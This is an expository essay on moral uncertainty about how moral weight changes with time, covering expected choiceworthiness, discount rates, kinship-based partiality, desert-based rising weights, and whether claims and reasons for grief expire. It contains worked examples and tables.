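# Moral uncertainty about values that differ in how long they stay morally significant

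## What moral uncertainty is, and how a value can lose significance with time

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral claims are true. It differs from uncertainty about facts because a person can know all of an action's consequences and still not know whether to take it. Moral views differ on how time affects moral significance. Some give a benefit to a person a century from now the same weight as the same benefit today, while others give it less weight for each year of delay. Under some views, certain claims, such as a claim to compensation, lapse after long enough. Someone unsure which of these views is right still has to decide how much to do now, how much to leave for later, and when an old claim no longer applies.

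An answer to this problem has to draw on four literatures: the philosophy of moral uncertainty, the ethics of discounting (giving less weight to later costs and benefits), work on whether reasons expire, and the economics of combining different people's discount rates. These literatures overlap only occasionally. One example is the thesis *Moral Uncertainty Over Policy Evaluation*, which treats the choice of a discount rate as a partly moral question and argues that experts in the relevant fields are better placed to answer it than moral philosophers or the public.

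### Credence, choiceworthiness and the averaging rule

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) begins with Alice, who has £20. She could eat at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four insecticide-treated bed nets, which would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows these facts, but she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she does not know whether she must donate or may go out to dinner.

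Two terms describe her position. Her *credence* in a moral view is her degree of belief in it, a number from 0 to 1. The *choiceworthiness* of an option, on a given view, is the strength of the reasons that view supplies for choosing it. Suppose Alice has credence 0.3 in a demanding view on which donating scores 100 and dinner 0, and credence 0.7 in a relaxed view on which dinner scores 10 and donating 0. (The figures are invented; only their relative sizes matter.) The rule that MacAskill and colleagues defend, *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, tells her to average each option's scores, weighting each view by her credence in it, and to pick the option with the highest average:

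EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

Here A is an option, C(Tᵢ) is the credence in moral view Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that view. Donating has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.3 × 100 = 30 and dinner has 0.7 × 10 = 7, so Alice should donate, even though she thinks the demanding view is probably false.

The main argument for averaging is that people already handle uncertainty about facts this way, and nothing about moral questions seems to call for a different method. One objection is that moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise, so it makes no sense to talk about their probability. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7. That digit could not have been otherwise either, yet someone who has not worked it out should be willing to pay about 10 cents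 for the bet, as averaging recommends.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists Ted Lockhart, Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli among the averaging rule's other defenders. It also describes the rival positions that a person should follow the single theory she finds most credible, or that she should give her moral doubts no weight. The averaging rule gives Alice a meaningful sum only if 100 on the demanding view and 10 on the relaxed one are amounts on the same scale, and it is far from obvious what would make that so.

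### Time profiles

In another of the book's cases, the members of a government know exactly what effects a carbon tax would have. It would leave people alive now worse off and, on balance, make people in the future better off. But the members don't know how to weigh one group against the other. To do that they would need, among other things, a *time profile*, which is the weight that a moral view gives to one unit of its value at each date.

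Economists have a standard notation for this. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, sets out the usual way of scoring a whole course of events: add up the well-being of everyone alive at each time t, multiply the total by a factor Δ(t), and sum over all times. In yearly steps,

V = Σₜ Δ(t) × W(t)

where W(t) is total well-being in year t and Δ(t) is how much well-being in that year counts relative to other years. The factor Δ(t) is the time profile. Writing it into the formula commits nobody to discounting, because, as Greaves points out, it could equal 1 everywhere.

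Three shapes cover most of what people believe about fading.

- **Constant weight.** Δ(t) = 1 at every date. A headache cured in 2126 counts for as much as one cured today.
- **Steady decline.** Δ(t) = exp(−rt), where r is the rate of pure time preference, the yearly percentage by which a view lowers the weight of welfare merely because it comes later.
- **A cut-off date.** Δ(t) = 1 up to some date and 0 afterwards. A view on which a claim to stolen property holds in full for fifty years and then lapses has this shape.

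Philosophers have proposed other profiles. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends one that declines towards a floor above zero, because under steady decline one life today would outweigh a billion lives far enough in the future. *Why We Should Negatively Discount the Well-Being of Future Generations* (2024) argues for a rising profile, on the ground that we can expect future people to be more morally deserving.

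Steady decline is easiest to grasp through its *half-life*, the time it takes for the weight to fall by half. Setting exp(−rT) equal to ½ and taking logarithms gives rT = ln 2, and so

T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r

At 3% a year the half-life is about 23 years, and at 1% it is about 69. (Compounding once a year instead of continuously shifts these figures by less than a year.) The weight halves over each further period of the same length and never reaches zero, whereas a profile with a cut-off has no half-life. The effect of a disagreement of two percentage points compounds over time. Greaves plots the curves in *Discounting for climate change*, an earlier draft of her survey. At 3% the weight is well below a tenth after a century and close to nothing after two, while at 1% more than a third is left after a century.

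The rate r in this formula is narrower than the "discount rate" in most policy debates. A social discount rate combines every reason for giving less value to later costs and benefits, including that later people will probably be richer, so an extra pound will do less for them. In Greaves's table of published rates, the economist William Nordhaus discounts at 5% a year, but only one of those five percentage points is pure time preference. Someone could accept the other four, which reflect expected growth, and still believe that welfare matters equally whenever it occurs.

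### Three durations that are easy to confuse

A time profile records how long a value matters. People easily confuse this with how long the valued thing lasts or how long anyone holds the value.

Alice's nets protect children for two years, and then the protection stops. That is a fact about nets, so even someone who thinks no value loses significance with time has to account for it. It belongs in W(t), the amount of benefit in each year. A donor who also lowered Δ(t) because nets wear out would be counting the wear twice.

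An attitude can also fade while its object still matters. In *Do Reasons Expire?*, Marušić (2018) describes his mother's sudden death at 55. His grief was intense, and he expected it to last as long as she mattered to him. Within a few weeks he was living much as he had before, but he writes that her death had not been undone and she had not stopped mattering. The case shows all three durations: her life ended in November 2007, his grief faded quickly, and her death remained a loss. Marušić grants that the dead come to matter somewhat less to the living over the years. But he argues that grief fades much sooner, so how long an attitude lasts is a poor measure of how long its object matters.

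The same caution applies to forecasts of what people will care about. The online essay *Value uncertainty* has a separate category, "predictive" uncertainty, for doubts about what a person's or a group's values will be in future. Some of the changes it covers come from learning, but others come from misinformation, copying people of high status, the approach of death or shifting hormone levels. If a charity's founder expects her successors to lose interest in its cause, that may well affect her plans, since they might divert the money, but it doesn't show that the cause will matter less.

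This distinction is harder to draw for a moral subjectivist, who thinks moral truth depends on somebody's judgement. If it depends on the judgement people will make later, a forecast of future attitudes is evidence about what will matter. For anyone else, a prediction that people will stop caring about a value is not by itself a reason to shorten its time profile.

### Fading from the present and fading from a fixed date

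"Weight falls with distance in time" leaves open where the distance starts, and there are two quite different answers.

On the first, the starting point is whatever moment the decision is made. Lloyd illustrates this with a person trapped in a bunker who can disarm only one of two missiles. The first will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days. The second will destroy a town in seventy years, when 6,000 people will live there. Lloyd measures the time from the choice to the harm. If the duty to save grows in proportion to the number of people, any constant discount rate above roughly 0.26% a year favours saving the first town, and at 3% the 6,000 count for about as much as 735 people in danger today. The weight of the second town rises as the strike approaches, because the starting point moves forward with the agent. At the same 3% rate, someone choosing 23 years before the strike will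 give its residents half weight, and someone choosing on the last day will give them almost full weight.

On the second answer, distance is measured from a particular event. Suppose that an official unlawfully seized a family's field in 1950, and that on some view the family's claim to its return loses 3% of its remaining weight each year after the seizure. The claim has half its original weight in 1973, a quarter in 1996 and about a tenth in 2026. A judge in 1960 and a judge in 2026 who both held this view would agree on all these figures, because both would count from the seizure and not from their own time.

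If a person discounts at a single constant rate r, her choices between future benefits don't reveal whether she measures time from each decision or from a fixed date. The weight of a benefit at date t₂ relative to one at an earlier date t₁ is exp(−r(t₂ − t₁)), which doesn't depend on the starting date. Millner and Heal (2018) make this point in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* and show that the two methods are not equivalent for a group whose members discount at different rates. The same is true for a single person who divides her credence among several rates and averages her views with unchanging weights.

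With other shapes, the difference between the two kinds of fading is immediately clear. Suppose a value counts fully for fifty years and then not at all. If the fifty years run from the present, someone deciding in 2026 ignores the year 2080, while someone deciding in 2040 gives it full weight. If they run from an event in 2000, the year 2080 has no weight, regardless of when the decision is made. The starting point also matters whenever a fading claim is weighed against a value that does not fade. The family's claim to its field weakens relative to such a value each year, whereas a benefit that is always ten years away does not weaken if fading is measured from the present.

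### The trustee

For example, a trustee runs a charitable fund and may spend it now or invest it and spend it later. She knows what each plan would achieve, so she is uncertain only about the moral question of how fast, if at all, the weight of welfare fades from the present onward. She gives credence 0.5 to view A, on which it fades at 3% a year, 0.3 to view B, on which it fades at 1% a year, and 0.2 to view C, on which it does not fade. On all three views, a benefit today has a weight of 1, though someone could dispute that assumption.

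| View | Credence | Today | 23 years | 69 years | 100 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3% a year) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| B (1% a year) | 0.3 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| C (no fading) | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

View A's 3% is higher than the rates of pure time preference that Greaves collects from economists and public bodies, which range from 0 to 2%. The higher figure makes the disagreement easy to see.

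If each view judges a plan by the total of its weighted benefits, the two formulas above fit together. Writing B(t) for the benefit a plan produces in year t, its expected choiceworthiness is

EC(plan) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × Σₜ Δᵢ(t) × B(t)

The inner sum is one view's verdict on the plan, and the outer sum weights the verdicts by credence.

Suppose the fund can help 100 people today or, after fifty years of investment, 300 people to the same degree. On view A, the later 300 count as much as 67 people now, so the trustee should spend now. On view B they count as much as 182, and on view C they count as the full 300, so on either view she should wait. Her credence is split equally between spending and waiting, so she considers neither plan more likely to be right. But more is at stake if B or C is true. Waiting loses the equivalent of helping 33 people today on A, but gains the equivalent of helping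 82 on B and 200 on C.

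## Judging whether moral weight falls with distance into the future

The trustee put half her credence in a view on which the moral weight of welfare falls by 3% a year, and most moral philosophers would consider that far too much. Lloyd quotes Toby Ord, who describes philosophers as "nearly unanimous" in rejecting any positive rate of pure time preference for society. Lloyd himself defends a positive rate, and he lists about two dozen works that argue against one. The trustee should give that agreement some weight, but the argument behind it is short enough for her to check, and it proves less than it seems to.

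### The case for equal weight

Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, criticised Jeremy Bentham for treating the nearness of a pleasure as part of its value. Sidgwick thought nearness mattered only because near things are more certain. Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 paper on saving is the usual starting point for the economics of discounting, called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination. He may not have believed this himself. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, suggest that he was repeating the standard view of the economist Arthur Pigou. They also quote a very different remark of Ramsey's, that the world will one day cool and everything will die, but at compound discount the present value of that is almost nothing.

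Derek Parfit objected to how heavily discounting reduces the weight of future events. At a discount rate of 5% a year, what happens to people next year counts for more than a thousand times as much as what happens to people in 200 years. He thought a mere difference in timing was "morally neutral". He accepted that remoteness in time roughly correlates with facts that do matter, but he thought the correlation was so rough that people should drop the discount rate. He later made the same case with the economist Tyler Cowen.

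Simon Caney gives the fullest version of the argument. He argues that political decisions should not favour some people over others because of morally irrelevant characteristics such as race, gender and class. Need and desert are relevant, but living later doesn't make anyone less deserving or make a toothache hurt less. The date of a person's life is therefore no better a reason than her race for giving her welfare less weight.

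The economist William Nordhaus attributed this attitude to the British utilitarian tradition. But Mogensen points out in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* that Caney rejects utilitarianism and that John Rawls, its best-known critic, saw no grounds for pure time preference either.

Mogensen nonetheless thinks Caney's argument is invalid. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, yet he doesn't believe that other people have a lower moral status or that everybody ought to put her first. His reasons are *agent-relative*, meaning that they depend on his relationship to her. Caney's argument shows that nobody's welfare is worth less in itself because of its date, but it leaves open whether people alive now have agent-relative reasons to put nearer generations first. Such reasons affect choiceworthiness, so they would lower a time profile just as a difference in value would.

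### The bunker and the surveys

In Lloyd's own view, which he calls *Robust Temporalism*, mere closeness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives, so people must sometimes save a smaller group sooner rather than a larger one later. He starts from the bunker case, a choice between saving 5,000 people in five days and 6,000 in seventy years. Many of the people he has asked would save the 5,000.

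Lloyd gives no count. He stipulates that all else is equal, but people don't always manage to reason as if that were true, and seventy years is long enough to evacuate a town or for a missile to rust in its silo. Anyone who tacitly allows a one-in-five chance that the second missile never kills anybody should expect 4,800 deaths from it on average (four-fifths of 6,000), and so has reason to save the 5,000 without discounting future lives at all.

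A critic could also blame the intuition on poor imagination, as Pigou did when he called people's "telescopic faculty" defective. Psychologists have found that people often imagine a future pleasure or pain as less intense than a present one, and that they picture their later selves somewhat as they picture other people. Lloyd doubts that this explains the bunker, because both towns are full of strangers, and neither should be harder to picture if little technical or social change happens in between. He cites one survey in which people who were more impatient in their private choices discounted less in public policy, and another in which private impatience didn't correlate with support for future-oriented policies. This is decent evidence that private and social discounting have different causes, but social discounting could still come from some other bias.

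Opponents of discounting often appeal to a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, who asked 401 people differently worded questions. Caney relies on the first two results below, and Lloyd points to the others.

- Comparing a death from pollution next year with one a hundred years from now, 64% called them equally bad.
- One policy would save 300 lives in the current generation and none in the next two, while another would save 100 in each of the three. The even spread won the support of 80%.
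- Respondents said how many lives a programme would have to save in a hundred years to match one that saves 100 lives this year. The median answer was 324.
- Programme A would save 55 lives now and 105 in 25 years, and Programme B would save 100 now and 50 in 25 years. B was the choice of 54%, though it saves ten fewer people.

Lloyd argues that Caney's two results don't count against Robust Temporalism. People who call two deaths equally bad are judging states of the world, whereas Robust Temporalism is about what people ought to do. Someone who cares about both nearness and equality between generations could well prefer the even spread. The remaining answers do look like discounting. A median of 324 corresponds to a rate of about 1.2% a year. Those who chose Programme B gave up 55 later lives for 45 immediate ones, which implies a rate of at least 0.8%. Lloyd adds that they rejected the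 more equal programme, though it was only slightly more equal.

He concludes that the survey on balance supports his view, but warns against drawing firm conclusions from a single study. The warning deserves more emphasis. A 54% majority is close to an even split, and Frederick suspected that his questions had produced some of the answers. Respondents asked to choose between fewer lives now and more lives later may infer that later lives could count for less, and they may have doubted that the later programme would work. Frederick found no preference for the current generation with many of his question formats.

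In other studies, too, people's answers depend on the question. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, surveyed 3,000 households and found that people gave lower priority to lives saved later. Guyse, Keller and Huynh (2020), in *Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time*, cite further evidence of this when people compare the present with one future date, but report that people prefer uniform sequences when the choice covers several periods. The trustee can infer that the intuition behind Robust Temporalism is common, but not that people would still have it if the question were reworded.

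### Nearness in time as a relationship

Lloyd needs to give Caney a reason, beyond intuitions, why closeness in time would matter. Many people think they owe more to friends, family and fellow citizens than to strangers, and Lloyd proposes that closeness in time is a relationship of the same sort.

He defines an agent's *region of moral concern* at a given moment as everything she could still causally affect. This excludes past events and anything so far away that a signal at the speed of light would arrive too late. An agent can have a duty to influence only events in this region. The person in the bunker now has almost the same region as the residents of Town One will have in five days. Her region differs more from that of Town Two's residents in seventy years, because by then no one will be able to affect the events of those seventy years. She therefore shares with Town One, but not with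 Town Two, a large set of events that either might have a duty to influence. Lloyd claims that this common burden strengthens her duty to save the people of Town One.

The account handles well an old objection from Gregory Kavka, who argued that distance in space doesn't reduce anyone's claim to help and asked why distance in time should be different. If two people will be in danger at the same moment, one next door to the rescuer and one across the world, their regions of moral concern overlap equally with the rescuer's present region, so Lloyd has no reason to put the neighbour first.

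Lloyd's argument works less well for animals and others who lack moral agency. They have no duties and therefore no region of moral concern, so nearness in time can't strengthen what people owe them. Lloyd accepts that it fits best with a hierarchy in which moral agents have stronger claims than other beings.

Lloyd also admits that he can't yet define "degree of overlap", and claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to his critics. Even that claim seems too strong, because sharing a stretch of the future is a much weaker tie than friendship. Mogensen considers a related idea, that living through the same historical moment creates a kind of solidarity, and concludes that any reasons it supplies must be very weak. If the same goes for overlapping regions, closeness in time might settle a choice between two towns of equal size, but it would be unlikely to outweigh a thousand extra deaths.

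### Why the weight has to level off

Lloyd's most useful argument for someone dividing her credence is one against the commonest form of his own view. Under steady decline, Δ(t) approaches zero. Write μ(n) for the strength of the duty to save n people from immediate death. Then at some distance T,

μ(1) > Δ(T) × μ(1,000,000,000)

and a person should save one life today in preference to a billion lives at T. If the duty grows in proportion to the number of people, T is the logarithm of a billion divided by the rate, or about 20.7/r. That comes to some 690 years at 3% and some 2,070 years at 1%. A lower rate postpones the result without removing it. Lloyd thinks no distance in time could justify such a choice, though he grants that some writers might disagree.

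His remedy is a profile that declines towards a floor. One simple formula with that shape is

Δ(t) = c + (1 − c) × exp(−rt)

where c is the floor. With c at 0.01, a hundred and one lives outweigh one life today however late they come. The analogy with special obligations supports this shape, because a friend's claim to help comes on top of a general duty that people owe to everyone. Closeness in time likewise adds something to the general duty, and when the addition has faded away the general duty remains. Such a profile can reverse a person's duties as the dates draw nearer, a consequence Lloyd accepts.

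The shape also matters in practice. Suppose a public health service could save more lives in total by waiting ten years for a drug's patent to expire. James Wilson argued that a pure discount rate would have to be at least 3% to justify buying the drug now, and that at 3% a benefit in a hundred years would count for less than a twentieth of one today, which he found implausible. Lloyd replies that this assumes a constant rate. If the weight has a floor, it can fall at 3% a year over the next decade and still be substantial a century from now.

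It is much harder to say how high the floor should be. Lloyd suggests that it might be more than slightly below 1/500, because the duty to save one person from death tomorrow could be more than slightly stronger than the duty to save 500 people from death in a million years. He then compares two uses of $3,500. It could save about one life soon through the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds bed nets, or, on the most favourable estimate, it could add 500 lives to the expected future by lowering the risk that biotechnology causes human extinction. If the floor is far enough below 1/500, the bed nets are the better choice. But published estimates of the cost of gaining a year of life by reducing that risk range from 10 cents to $100, and this thousandfold uncertainty can easily matter more than a disagreement about the floor. At $100 per year of life, $3,500 adds half a life, so the bed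 nets are the better choice even with no discounting.

A floor of this size would change very little for the trustee, who is choosing between today and fifty years from now, because at 3% a year the weight takes about 207 years to fall to 1/500. Someone deciding how to store nuclear waste would have to take the floor into account, because the effects of that decision last much longer.

### Discounting for kinship

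Mogensen bases his case on kinship, a stronger relationship than shared time. People may put their own children first, and to some extent they must. They may also favour their grandchildren, though less, and each later generation less again. If the next generation are the children, nephews and nieces of people now alive, concern may decline with each generation. Mogensen calls this *discounting for kinship*. His title borrows a phrase from the economist Nicholas Stern, who thought that no other ethical argument for a positive rate had any traction.

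Parfit had dismissed the idea in less than a page. He accepted that concern for kin may decline, but denied that this could support a standard discount rate. One of his reasons was that family ties give a person duties to relatives on top of what they owe everyone. As those ties weaken, a remote descendant's claim may fall to the level of a stranger's, but there is no reason for it to fall further, whereas a constant rate reduces it towards zero.

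Mogensen agrees about the shape of the discount and uses it to limit how steep the discount may be. At 1.5% a year, welfare in 500 years has about 1/1,710 of its present weight. Anyone who discounts that heavily on grounds of kinship must also be willing to put one member of the present group ahead of 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen thinks "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". He finds it plausible that the weight should never fall below 1/500. Lloyd's argument depends on the same figure, but his conclusion about bed nets requires a floor clearly below 1/500, which is lower than the one Mogensen proposes. Both base the number only on a sense of how much partiality is too much. Mogensen concludes that the interests of very large future populations could still demand great sacrifices today.

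Kinship also applies to fewer people than a discount rate does. Bjørn Lomborg asked whether rich countries should cut emissions for the sake of poor countries' future inhabitants or help the poor people living there now. Many citizens of rich countries are equally unrelated to both groups, so kinship gives them no reason to favour the present one. On kinship grounds, the right rate for that decision would seem to be zero. The rate would also differ from person to person, since each person has different relatives.

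Mogensen answers by considering what people have reason to do jointly rather than individually. Suppose that Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and an unrelated third person are drowning, and the two mothers can save exactly two of them if they act together. Intuitively, they should save their own two children. Yet neither mother individually has a reason to prefer the other's child to the third person. They have reason to prefer that pair only jointly. In the same way, Mogensen argues, "the world community now" may have joint reasons to put the next generation ahead of later ones. From the community's standpoint, no future person is a stranger, so a single profile for everyone makes sense.

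The drowning case is persuasive, but extending it from two mothers to all of humanity is a large step. As Mogensen notes, a group that includes Hiroko is not itself her son's parent, so her reasons don't automatically become the group's. He leaves open how the group acquires its reasons, who belongs to it, and whether its reasons bind any member. Adopting the standpoint of humanity doesn't justify a lower floor on moral weight either. No humans live on other planets, outside the world community, but that is an accident and shouldn't affect how steeply anyone may discount.

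Common sense lets parents buy their child an expensive present when the money could do far more for a child in extreme poverty, but it doesn't require them to. Mogensen suspects that morality requires much less partiality towards close family than it permits. A permission to favour one's children is no reason against treating everyone alike. Someone who includes kinship in an expected choiceworthiness calculation should therefore count only the required partiality, and moral weight then falls much more slowly with distance into the future.

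### Harming people and failing to save them

Parfit also held that kinship could never justify discounting grave harms, because inflicting them is equally wrong whatever our relationship to the victims. Caney discusses a broader position, on which human rights violations count fully whenever they occur, even if other costs and benefits are discounted.

Mogensen finds Parfit's claim hard to believe. It may be permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one, but the reasons against doing so are much stronger if the one is your own child. He adds that large policies change who comes to exist. A few centuries from now there may be nobody who would have existed under a different climate policy, and on some accounts a policy can't harm people unless it makes them worse off. The trolley reply is better, since the other depends on a disputed account of harm.

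Lloyd argues in the opposite direction from Parfit. Friendship seems to strengthen the duty not to harm as well as the duty to help, because most people would demand that more lives be saved in return for sacrificing a friend than a stranger. So if closeness in time resembles friendship, the duty not to harm should also fade with distance in time, and it may fade faster than the duty to help. Suppose that killing one stranger today would be permissible only if it saved at least five others. Some people Lloyd has spoken to think that an act that kills a stranger in fifty years' time would need to save only four others at that date. If five saved lives exactly balance one killing today, their answer implies that over fifty years the duty not to kill loses at least a fifth of its strength relative to the duty to save. Lloyd finds this reasonably plausible but leaves the question open.

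In climate policy, for example, burning coal harms future people, whereas declining to build them a sea wall only fails to protect them. If rights violations never lose moral weight over time but duties of aid do, the case for cutting emissions stays as strong over the centuries while the case for the sea wall weakens. If duties not to harm fade faster than duties of aid, the objection to burning coal weakens sooner. A moral view may therefore need to specify separately how the weight of harming and the weight of saving change over time, and a person unsure between these positions can't represent each of them by a single rate.

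### A weight that rises

Almost everyone in this debate thinks the moral weight of people's welfare should either stay equal or decline with distance into the future. *Why We Should Negatively Discount the Well-Being of Future Generations*, by Matthew Price, argues that it should rise, because we have reason to prioritize the welfare of people who are more morally deserving and reason to expect that future people will be more deserving than people today.

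To support the first premise, Price imagines two strangers in equally severe pain. One viciously attacked the other, and the attack injured them both. Someone with a single dose of painkiller seems to have more reason to give it to the victim, though the attacker's pain is still bad and there is still some reason to relieve it.

Price extrapolates the second premise from history. Moral concern has widened from the tribe towards all of humanity and, increasingly, animals, and he cites the abolition of slavery and the growth of human rights institutions. He treats the wars and genocides of recent centuries as outliers from a long trend. His argument also requires that moral standards are moving towards the moral truth, that individuals improve along with their societies, and that later people live up to their beliefs at least as well as people do now. Each of these assumptions is contestable,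 and all of them must keep holding for the projection to work over thousands of generations.

A different problem is that if later people give more to charity only because they are richer, they are lucky and hardly deserve credit for it. Price answers that his argument relies on later people having better moral attitudes, which are part of who a person is, and that someone who rushes into a burning building deserves credit for bravery even if they were lucky to be brave. A sceptic may reply that nobody chooses their attitudes either. Price concedes that if this kind of luck rules out desert, then probably nobody deserves anything and his second premise fails.

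Price finally appeals to moral uncertainty. Someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness has a reason to give future welfare extra weight if she has an appreciable credence that desert matters and believes that future people are more likely to be better than worse. If she has credence 0.9 in equal weight and 0.1 in a desert view that counts welfare a century from now at 1.5 times its present weight, the average weight is 1.05. (These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that both views use the same scale.) Views on which weight declines would lower the average, as would concern for the worse off if later people will be richer. Price accepts that the right rate could be positive, zero or negative. He has shown that a low credence in a rising weight belongs in the calculation, but not that the credence should be higher.

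### Time itself, or something that goes with it

Price presents his conclusion as a rate of pure time preference, but his argument does not depend on the date. If people in 2200 turned out crueller than people today, the same reasoning would give their welfare less weight. Weighting by kinship does not depend on the date either, because what counts is distance in the family tree. Lloyd distinguishes his own view from several others that use time as a stand-in for something else. Avner de-Shalit, for instance, ties weight to membership of a shared moral community, which people further in the future are less likely to belong to.

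Someone who believes that moral weight falls with time can check what she really believes by imagining cases in which the date changes but whatever usually changes with it stays the same, or the reverse.

| What the weight follows | A case that separates it from the date | Weight in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Kinship | Two people unrelated to the giver, one alive now and one in 2126 | Equal |
| Shared community | A people that keeps its values for centuries | No decline while the values last |
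| Prosperity | A person in 2126 who is as poor as someone today | Equal |
| Moral desert | A later generation that behaves worse than this one | Lower |
| Time itself | Two people alike in every respect except date | Lower for the later one |

If her belief disappears when the companion does, she should drop the discount and weigh the companion directly. If she mistakes the companion for distance in time, she may discount the wrong people. *“Future generations” are already here* (2012), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, notes that generations overlap, so discounting by date also gives different weights to people who are alive at the same time. At 3% a year, with 25 years between generations, the lifetime welfare of people over fifty counts for about twice as much as their children's and about four times as much as their grandchildren's. Few people who discount because they feel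 remote from the distant future can have meant to give less weight to their living grandchildren.

Discounting on the grounds that later people will be richer has the same problem. Parfit objected that even if most later people are better off, some will be poor, and a discount by date reduces the weight of their welfare too. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that rich people alive at that time will be better placed to help them, and that asking people today to do it may be unfair. But even if they are right about who should help, it doesn't follow that a poor person's welfare matters less in 2126, and she would still go without that help if her rich contemporaries did nothing.

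Other things that change with distance in time are matters of fact, such as the uncertainty of distant effects, which Moller (2006) separates from the question of whether future people count for less. Stern's rate of 0.1% a year represents one such fact, the risk that humanity will have died out. A person who already allows for that risk when she estimates a plan's benefits should not also lower her time profile for it.

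The trustee could easily make this mistake. Suppose she gave half her credence to view A because she thought people in fifty years will be richer and will get less good from her help. The plan's figure of 300 people already accounts for their wealth, because it assumes the fund would help each of them as much as each of the 100 people it could help today. Cutting the 300 to 67, as view A does, would count their wealth twice. If she has no other reason to believe that moral weight fades at 3% a year, she should move the credence she gave view A to view C, and then every view she takes seriously favours waiting.

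## Judging whether a claim from the past has expired

A claim can also arise from a past event, such as a theft, a promise or a dead parent's wish. The arguments about future welfare don't settle how long these claims last. Someone can think a toothache in 2126 matters as much as one today and still think a promise made in 1926 no longer binds anybody.

People who call such a claim "expired" may mean any of three things. Take the family whose field an official seized in 1950.

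- The claim *fades* if it loses weight merely because time passes.
- The state *discharges* the claim if it gives back the field and pays for the lost harvests, or if the family freely lets the matter drop.
- A stronger reason *overrides* the claim if, for example, the state needs the field to house flood victims. The claim keeps its full weight. Once the flood victims leave, the family can have the field back, and the state probably owes them rent.

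A time profile should include only fading, meaning the weight a claim loses through the passage of time itself. A judge who lowered the claim's weight every year because states often pay some compensation would also lower it for families that never received any.

### Grief

Grief is a good place to look for claims that fade without being met, because nobody can make up for a death. Marušić, whose grief for his mother passed within weeks, accepts four statements that are hard to reconcile: grief responds to reasons, his reason for grieving was that his mother had died, her death has not changed since, and he is not wrong to grieve less now.

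He had a job to do and children to look after, but Marušić calls these the wrong kind of reasons to stop grieving. They show that it would be good for him to stop, but have no bearing on whether her death is still a loss.

He considers four other answers and rejects them all. One is that reasons never expire, so everyone who recovers from grief is making a mistake. He objects with an imaginary species, invented by the philosopher Dan Moller, whose members feel a spouse's death as deeply after half a century as after half an hour. They don't seem more rational than humans. Another answer treats distance in time like distance in kinship. People have more reason to grieve for their own mothers than for other people's, and perhaps more reason to grieve for a recent death than an old one. But a woman who wakes from a ten-year coma and learns that her mother died in the accident that injured her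 would not be relieved to hear that it happened ten years ago.

If grief is a process of healing, the reason for it ends when the mourner has healed. Marušić objects that mourners would then look forward to the end of grief as patients look forward to recovery, but people who expect to go on loving the dead often dread that end. Freud thought grief was a kind of work, which might also explain why the reason for it ends. But pulling up weeds removes the reason for weeding, and grieving does not change the death.

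Marušić concludes that reasons for grief expire and that mourners can't understand why. They can attend to the loss, or they can see themselves as creatures who recover from losses, but they can't combine the two views, which he calls "double vision".

The coma case is the part of the argument most useful for drawing up a time profile. If the reason to grieve faded at 3% a year, the woman would wake with only about three-quarters of the reason she would have had on the day of the accident. That seems wrong. Unlike someone who lost a mother ten years ago and has recovered, she has not yet grieved. So even if reasons for grief expire, the passage of time does not make them expire.

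In *Emotion, Attention, and Reason*, Peet and Pitcovski think mourners can understand the change in their grief after all. They reject the assumption that a person who has a good reason for an emotion ought to be feeling it. Someone counting the windows of the Chrysler Building has evidence for countless beliefs about the street around her, but she isn't irrational to ignore it, because she would lose count if she stopped to form those beliefs. Similarly, a reason for sadness calls for sadness only while the person has it in mind, and practical and moral considerations properly affect what she should think about. Soon after a death, a mourner needs to think about it to rearrange her life, and later her work and family need her attention more. The considerations that Marušić rejected as reasons to grieve less are therefore good reasons to think about something else.

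This explains why grief can return. A smell may remind someone of a parent who died twenty years ago, and her sadness then seems entirely appropriate, which is hard to explain if her reason to grieve has expired. The account is less successful at explaining why grief weakens. Peet and Pitcovski suggest that later sadness is weaker because people attend to fewer aspects of the loss at once. But a widower who spends the tenth anniversary going over everything he lost will probably still feel less sad than he did in the first week, and it would be harsh to call that a failure. He may have forgotten some of what he lost, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

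### From emotions to duties

One of Peet and Pitcovski's examples shows that little of this applies to duties. A friend borrowed a large sum from you years ago and never repaid it. On a pleasant evening out, you aren't angry and don't need to be. Then the friend mentions an extravagant purchase, you remember the debt, and your anger is justified, though the friend has owed you the same amount all evening.

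A debtor can't escape a debt by turning his attention to other things. Marušić's main evidence that reasons for grief expire is that something is wrong with being stuck in grief. That intuition doesn't apply to debt, since nobody thinks a man who repays a loan after thirty years is stuck. The only thing a debtor can do that compares to finishing grieving is to finish paying.

Fading indignation is therefore weak evidence that an injustice has stopped mattering. Duties to have or show a feeling are an exception. If grief may properly fade, then a duty to wear mourning or observe a day of remembrance may fade with it. Marušić leaves injustice for another occasion, but he doesn't see how people can properly come to terms with the past if it is somehow all right for them to get used to injustice and nobody can say why.

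### When circumstances change

In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, Waldron (2004) argues that an injustice can end even if nobody has put it right. He calls this *supersession* and attributes it to changed circumstances, not to the passage of time.

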